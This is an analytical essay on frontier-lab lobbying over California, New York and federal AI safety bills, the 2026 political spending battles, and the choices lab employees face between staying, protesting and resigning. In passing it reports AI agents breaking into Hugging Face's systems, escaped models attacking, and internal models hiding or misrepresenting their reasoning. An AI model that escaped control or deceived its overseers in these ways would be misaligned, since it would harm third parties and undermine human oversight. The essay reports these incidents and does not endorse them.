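In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It asked him to remove the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had happened, and to drop a planned state agency for frontier models. Under Anthropic's alternative, companies would have designed their own safety plans and faced greater liability for causing a catastrophe if their plans had been poor. Wiener dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to enforce standards before harm occurred. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting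 that it regulated models based on their size and cost without considering how people used them.

Amodei explains this caution by saying that laws written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That was a fair concern in 2024, when companies were still working out how to test their models, and it justifies keeping the details flexible. But it is a weaker reason for stopping the state from acting before a disaster, since Anthropic itself was warning about disasters that no lawsuit could put right.

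Anthropic's requests probably didn't determine whether the bill became law, because its larger rivals wanted Newsom to reject it outright. But Wiener weakened the bill partly to satisfy Anthropic, the most sympathetic of the big labs, and it still didn't become law.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and a report on each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, protect whistleblowers, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. An earlier version also required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

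Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company preferred federal rules but said that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not endorse it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already signed the European code or a federal testing agreement.

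Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version when regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. Anthropic's endorsement was unusual, but the law placed little direct burden on the company, which was already doing most of what it required.

New York's RAISE Act went further when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes that brought it close to SB 53. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to pass her changes the following year. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.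 New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and created an office to oversee the developers.

Anthropic now lists RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it helped to pass. But when the legislature passed the stronger version of RAISE, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. There is no good public evidence that Anthropic asked Hochul for her changes.

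In both states, the final laws mostly required things the leading labs already did. They left out proposals to ban the release of dangerous models and require outside audits, which would have taken decisions away from the companies. The labs' voluntary practices therefore seem both to have helped lawmakers pass laws and to have limited what those laws required. California's legislature was willing to go further in 2024, before any lab had endorsed a state law, so the labs' example doesn't explain its interest in the subject. That example may have been what persuaded Newsom to sign a weaker bill after rejecting the stronger one.

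### Two networks of political money

The state laws made AI regulation an issue in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light federal rules, began in August 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, along with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in OpenAI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (hrnews1, 2026) reports that the Brockmans gave $25 million and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

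Two former members of Congress founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's policy arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) quotes the company's condition that nobody may use the money to influence an election, but the gifts may free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC, and Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

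The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election filings that the two sides spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Later figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* are slightly higher, with about $15 million for Bores and $8 million against him. He lost in June even though his supporters had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so money alone doesn't explain the result. But the race showed legislators that if they wrote an AI law, opponents could spend millions of dollars against them.

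Leading the Future's victory had other downsides. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political campaign, according to reporting reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

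| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter safety rules | Light federal rules |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

The winning percentages are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Some of the group's candidates also don't share its views. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

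Public First had clearer successes with Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Both won seats in the House of Representatives, but they might have won without the money, because public opinion was already moving in their direction. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good to society, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning in several states after campaigning against data centres and the technology industry. The spending probably did reassure legislators that somebody would help them if Leading the Future attacked them for regulating AI.

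Passing a law is much harder than blocking one. A bill has to get through both chambers of Congress and usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election.

### Congress in the autumn of 2026

Several federal bills were already pending. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would require safety frameworks, outside audits twice a year and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also preempt (override) state laws on how companies develop AI models, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development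 if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Pressure grew over the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested he didn't want new rules.

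In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on AI safety. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and sending in government auditors. The plan would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

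That day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids debate but fails if one senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Frontier labs would have had to give the board each new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

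Cruz said that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that federal standards should also deal with the "patchwork of state laws". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he objected on the same day as the signing of the White House accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the companies' statement of principles when he declined to commit to legislation. The voluntary pledge seems to have given him a reason to wait.

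Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that in earlier fights over preemption, Congress rarely overrode state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. A deal is most likely when an industry fears many different state rules more than a single federal one. This suggests another way the labs' support for state laws could lead to federal regulation. By helping to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois, Anthropic gave its less willing rivals a reason to accept federal rules. But those rivals can now ask for preemption in return, and they might get it in exchange for a weak federal law.

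### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a bill of its own. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review these developers regularly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the bill exempts smaller companies. It covers developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or their AI research costs them over $1 billion a year.

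The bill's procedure for stopping a dangerous model has several steps, described partly in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and partly by Calvin:

1. An evaluator that has registered with the Commerce Department finds an imminent risk, and reports it within 72 hours. The lab can pay the evaluator, but the fee can't depend on the findings.
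2. The department decides whether the risk is serious enough. The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
3. The department explains in detail why nothing less than stopping the model would prevent the harm.
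4. A federal judge in Washington decides whether to suspend the model, taking into account the harm to the developer.

Officials couldn't use this procedure for a model they expected to help criminals cause $600 million of damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that AI-powered fraud wouldn't qualify at all. thezvi notes that the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't qualify either.

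Anthropic took the figures from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophes that a company must plan for and report on. High figures there just keep the paperwork focused on large disasters. In Anthropic's draft, though, the same figures limit when the government can act, and the danger must also be imminent. The draft also lists fewer dangers than Amodei's June essay, which included automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

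The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53 and RAISE. In June, Anthropic had said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should override state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Bores, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws.

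### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

Calvin thought some parts of the draft were sensible, but that passing it would reduce people's protection from catastrophe. He was angriest about the combination of two provisions. One appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, even through their own courts. The other made it very hard for the federal government to do so. His complaint had practical relevance because several states were already suing OpenAI and asking courts to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

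Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, was kinder, calling the proposal "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier labs had offered. He liked its rules on evaluators' access to information but found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He was also surprised that the government wouldn't license the evaluators, because without licences they might compete to offer labs the cheapest and least demanding reviews.

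Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal form, and had left out newer ideas that were not ready. He defended the role of the courts as protection against abuse and noted that the government would keep its national security powers and export controls, which it had already used against Anthropic in June. He also made concessions, saying that Anthropic would rewrite the section on preemption to give states a clearer role and that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. He added that the company was looking for ways to stop labs from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

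Calvin then listed the draft among several things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, including its huge computing contracts, its use of Claude to speed up AI research, and the removal of its promise to pause. Amodei agreed that some of these were mistakes and, in thezvi's summary, accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. But he argued that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety over the past year far outweighed the list. His examples included SB 53, the delayed release of its Mythos-class models, the fight with the Pentagon, and his June call for the power to block releases, which he says drew intense attacks.

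Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses, but they don't explain the draft or answer Calvin's question, which was why a company that warned of extinction would make it so hard for a government to stop a dangerous model. A company can accept a large loss for safety in one decision and, in another, send its lobbyists to Congress with a bill that protects it from regulators.

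### The five principles of 30 November

Four weeks after the election, Amodei published five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest summary:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- A government agency, or outsiders it approves, would test the models and audit the companies. The authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
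- Labs would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company with a much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop the training or release of those that didn't.

These go well beyond the draft, as the main differences show:

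| | Draft bill, October | Principles, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |
| When a model can be stopped | Imminent danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
| Outside checks | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Government-approved testing and audits, plus embedded evaluators |
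| AI that improves AI | No waiting period | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which the regulator can extend |
| Lawsuits after harm | State liability law remains | Liability remains, even for companies that follow the regulations |

Some of this change may reflect Anthropic's progress on ideas that Cimino had called unready in October. But the company had also just faced weeks of criticism from people whose good opinion it wants, and voters had elected a Congress more hostile to the AI industry. It isn't possible to separate these causes. If the criticism mattered, Anthropic's reputation for caution gave outsiders some power over it, as defenders of the race to the top would hope.

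An essay also commits a company to less than a bill does. thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they would have much force. He thinks a company could write a required risk assessment that looks thorough but means little, and he cites Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as a warning. Whoever drafts the law will have to decide what counts as unacceptable and who has to prove it, and the October draft shows how much a company can win back at that stage.

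### Who is capturing whom?

The two groups that accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture mean almost opposite things. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging startups. He thinks it wants heavy rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Safety advocates think the company wants rules too light to stop it.

The record mostly contradicts Sacks's charge that Anthropic is trying to build barriers against newcomers. If he were right, the laws Anthropic supports should burden small companies most, and Anthropic should welcome new agencies and licences. But SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Anthropic's federal framework has a similar limit. In 2024 the company also asked California to drop a proposed new agency. Its June proposal for an FAA-style system fits the charge better, since compulsory testing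 could eventually burden a young company that grew large enough to qualify.

A subtler version of his charge is more plausible. A law that requires what Anthropic already does burdens less careful rivals, such as xAI, more than it burdens Anthropic. But the theory of a race to the top also predicts that Anthropic would support such a law, so its support for SB 53 is consistent with both explanations. Support for rules that go beyond its current practice is better evidence of sincerity. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is such a rule. Anthropic was only trying a 14-day wait itself, and its business plan depends on using its models to build better ones.

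Safety advocates would expect Anthropic to support disclosure, resist any power to stop the company, and trade away state laws for a weak federal one. The request to remove early enforcement from SB 1047 fits this expectation well, and so does the October draft. Amodei's June essay and November principles don't fit, since in both he asked for a power to block Anthropic's own models. Neither does his opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws, which would have freed the company from state rules without its giving anything up.

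Anthropic had a legitimate reason to fear a strong regulator in 2026. The government had banned its products in February, in what a judge later called illegal retaliation, and forced its newest models offline in June. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might limit the emergency powers of an executive they didn't trust. But Anthropic's draft would also obstruct an official facing a real emergency. thezvi suggests a formal power to stop a model at once, which the company could then quickly challenge in court. That would protect a lab from a hostile president without leaving a dangerous model running until a judge ruled.

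The other labs have done less to support regulation and more to prevent it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 and did not endorse SB 53, and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against Bores. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that would have to replace them. Anthropic's record looks good compared with those of these companies, but worse when measured against the bills that legislators proposed before any lab helped rewrite them.

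## Employees who stay, protest or resign

Employees have already had a large effect in some of these cases. Google's staff pressured it into leaving Project Maven in 2018, OpenAI's staff forced Sam Altman's return in 2023, and Greg Brockman cancelled a $25 million political gift after OpenAI employees objected. A frontier lab depends on researchers who are hard to replace, and many of them say they fear what they are building. They can stay and work on the problem, protest, or resign.

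### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. But managers listen more carefully to employees who might leave, and can safely ignore those who never would. Once employees resign, they can no longer take part in internal discussions.

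Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first. If a lab has 100 safety researchers and the ten most worried resign, only the 90 who are less worried will be there for the next argument about whether to release a model.

Hirschman also wrote about organisations that harm the public. An employee who resigns from a company that makes a dangerous technology is still exposed to it, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad shop's goods. A worried employee may therefore stay to prevent the worst, and staying seems more important as things get worse. Hirschman had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign over it. He thought this reasoning could keep people in their posts long after they should have left. Anthropic's founders apply similar reasoning to a whole company when they say it has to be at the frontier because others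 would be less careful.

### Would somebody else do the job?

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job in a weapons laboratory. George opposes chemical weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If results are all that matter, George should probably accept. Williams objected that George would then have to treat his deepest convictions as just one more item in the calculation.

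The replaceability argument is the calculation that troubled Williams. What a person changes by holding a job is the difference between what they do there and what their replacement would do. For somebody at a frontier lab, that means comparing both the safety work and the help each person would give to the race:

Effect of staying = (own safety work − replacement's safety work) − (own help to the race − replacement's help to the race)

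Here are some invented numbers, in arbitrary units of risk:

| | Safety researcher | Pretraining researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Own safety work | 10 | 1 |
| Replacement's safety work | 7 | 0 |
| Own help to the race | 2 | 10 |
| Replacement's help to the race | 2 | 8 |
| Effect of staying | +3 | −1 |

The safety researcher does only 3 units of good by staying, because a replacement would have done most of the same safety work. The pretraining researcher, who works on the first and most expensive stage of building a model, does harm by staying, despite caring more about safety than a replacement would. Being unusually good at the job is a reason for the safety researcher to stay and for the pretraining researcher to leave.

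The second result reverses if the replacement would be equally good at pretraining. Staying then helps the race no more than resigning would, and comes out at +1. People who say "somebody else would do it" assume the replacement would be equally good. But labs pay some researchers enormous sums, which suggests they don't think the next applicant would be just as good.

The safety researcher's answer isn't certain either, because safety work can make AI more useful and so speed up the race. While at OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) note in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that this technique made ChatGPT possible. If the safety researcher in the example speeds up the race by 6 instead of 2, and the replacement still speeds it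 up by 2, staying has an effect of −1.

Where people go also matters. A pretraining researcher who moves to a rival helps the rival instead, so the race as a whole may not slow at all. Moving to safety work in the same lab might do more good than leaving. Suppose resigning gains 1 unit compared with carrying on. If the researcher would also be 2 units better in the safety job than whoever else might get it, changing jobs gains 3.

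### Example, information and shares

That calculation leaves out a resignation's effect on other people. A resignation that leads ten colleagues to leave or a senator to write a bill could matter far more than the loss of the employee's own work. But most resignations attract little attention, and nobody knows in advance which will be the exceptions.

Employees can see models and test results months before the public does. Somebody who leaves can describe what they saw, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. Staying can also give employees access to a company's leaders. In 2025 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote a document for his colleagues on why he remained very worried about future systems. He then published a version as evhub (2025), *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, in which he thanks Jared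 Kaplan, one of the company's founders, for discussing it with him. A former employee could have written the same essay but would have found it harder to get Kaplan's attention.

Leaving doesn't always end a person's influence, although few people who resign can expect a career like Christiano's. He left OpenAI in 2021, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. That committee can halt a release, so he has more formal power over OpenAI's models than nearly all of the company's employees.

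Shares can affect an employee's judgement as well as their willingness to act on it. Suppose a researcher thinks the arguments for staying and leaving are about equal, and will receive shares worth $3 million if she stays another year. She may sincerely come to find the arguments for staying more convincing. After Anthropic's listing, many employees became rich on paper but could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Until then, employees would lose money if their public criticism lowered the share price. But once people have sold their shares, they can more easily afford to resign.

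### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounded because the amount did not grow with the company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had promised 20 units in all, which would be 2 percent of its total once that reached 1,000. The promise also set no yearly amount, so managers could always say that the computing power would come later.

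Leike and Sutskever both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune reported later that month that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

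The researchers had stayed and argued for what the company had promised them, but they still hadn't got it. Their managers had to choose between giving scarce chips to them and to people working on the next product. The resignations didn't restore the team or its computing power. But Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he continued to work on AI safety, now for one of OpenAI's competitors. Dario Amodei's argument about recruitment relies on careful companies being rewarded in this way.

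### The exit agreements

The same month, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from saying it existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

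Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed by the clause, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their shares and releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

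This protest worked much better than the argument over computing power. The demand was specific, the documents were hard to deny, and OpenAI gave up very little by making the change. The issue also mattered to current employees who had no strong views about AI safety, since they too would want to keep their shares when they left. Kokotajlo's refusal helped create the news story, but the documents probably forced the company to act so quickly. An employee who resigned saying only that OpenAI had a poor safety culture would have given the company nothing so specific to correct.

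### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. A researcher who warned that a lawful product might cause a disaster would have little protection.

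The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former employees could criticise the company openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other ways of reporting it had failed.

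California's SB 53 later put some of this into law. Since January 2026, the law has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and tell whoever reports one what is being done about it. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, since the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would also have protected whistleblowers.

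The protection is narrower than the letter asked for. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher might not qualify. It protects reports to officials and managers but not confidential disclosures to the press. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific danger, which is harder to show if the concern is that the whole industry is moving too fast.

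### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, that broader concern had become common inside the labs. On 28 July employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

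Those tools would include ways to check whether a rival has slowed down. Nolan (2026) emphasises in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The first day's list had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

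An early count in thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, sets the signatures against the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's higher share may show that it attracts more worried people. But its chief executive had signed, so its employees had less to fear from signing, and a few may have felt they should. The staff totals include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, so the percentages don't show what share of the technical staff agreed.

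The statement was a very mild form of protest. It asked nothing of the companies, and the two with the most signatories publicly agreed with it. In 2018 Google's employees asked Google to give up a contract, whereas the 2026 signatories asked the government to solve a problem that their employers said they could not solve alone. That is reasonable if the labs are in the situation of the two-lab example, where a lab that is careful alone only helps its rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position in almost exactly those terms. But signing such a statement is weak evidence that a person would oppose their own employer.

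Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, found the wording too soft. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi thinks the vagueness was worth accepting to get so many senior signatures. Some signatories were blunter in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder.

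A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" in Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. This was more than the employees had asked for. He also cited the recent attacks by escaped AI models, so the employees' letter was not his only reason.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

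Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had signed the July statement. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent AI that could improve itself.

Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr, citing his interview with the Wall Street Journal. In his post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He wanted the American labs to agree to slow down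 together, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". The title's word "whistleblower" is misleading because he was objecting to a race that he thought no company could run responsibly, not reporting misconduct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also points out that the researcher called the labs' safety work inadequate under such pressure, not fake.

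Coxon's testimony partly supports both Anthropic's defenders and its critics. Though a critic himself, he found the company's safety efforts sincere and saw no corners cut while he worked there. But he also thought this sincerity helped keep people in the race, which is the critics' main argument. He had been there only four months, working on pretraining, so he may not have seen every important safety decision.

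He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, giving up a large potential gain, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as a way to raise the company's value. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked him in November why he had not given them up, he called them "blood money" and said "I like money, bro," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later he pledged to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. If a man who had resigned over the danger of extinction found his shares hard to give up, shares probably also affect the judgement of employees who stay.

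Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He said the risk from present models was low. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

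Hubinger did not resign with Coxon. Stanciuc and Hindustan Times described him as working at Anthropic when he wrote the post, and in late November *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still called him the company's alignment lead.

The replaceability argument can help explain why the two men made different choices even though they agreed about the danger. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's was meant to make them safer. By November, though, Coxon was unsure that he had been right. He said he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might even go back to a lab. His doubt is reasonable as far as the work itself goes, but his resignation made news around the world, and a move to another team would not have.

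### What staff were saying in November

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some of the models had been hard or impossible to control in tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations of it. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

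Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic has a good point. If the main worry is that models will help build more dangerous successors, using them only inside the company doesn't remove it. It would also leave outsiders knowing less about what the models can do. But this reply doesn't address the fear about executives, which the employees were in a good position to judge.

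Two dozen sources can't show how common these views are among the thousands of people at the two companies, and the most worried are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the report reveals a distrust of executives that the July statement, which employees signed with their chief executive, could not. A few months later, employees, possibly different ones, anonymously told a journalist that they didn't trust executives with the decision. Congressman Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anonymity seriously limits this kind of protest, because Casar could not easily question people whose names he didn't know.

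### Did the resignations slow anything down?

Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development four days after Coxon's post, and other leaders soon agreed with him. KSAT's *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) notes that the leaders' consensus came after the resignation. But much else had happened in the weeks before:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models escape a test and break into Hugging Face's systems |
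| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier", with Amodei among the signatories |
| August | A source at the labs describes a broad change in thinking about how to scale models safely |
| 3 September | Sponsors of state AI laws call the recent incidents a "warning shot" |
| 6 September | Pachocki warns against continuing at full speed for much longer |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development |

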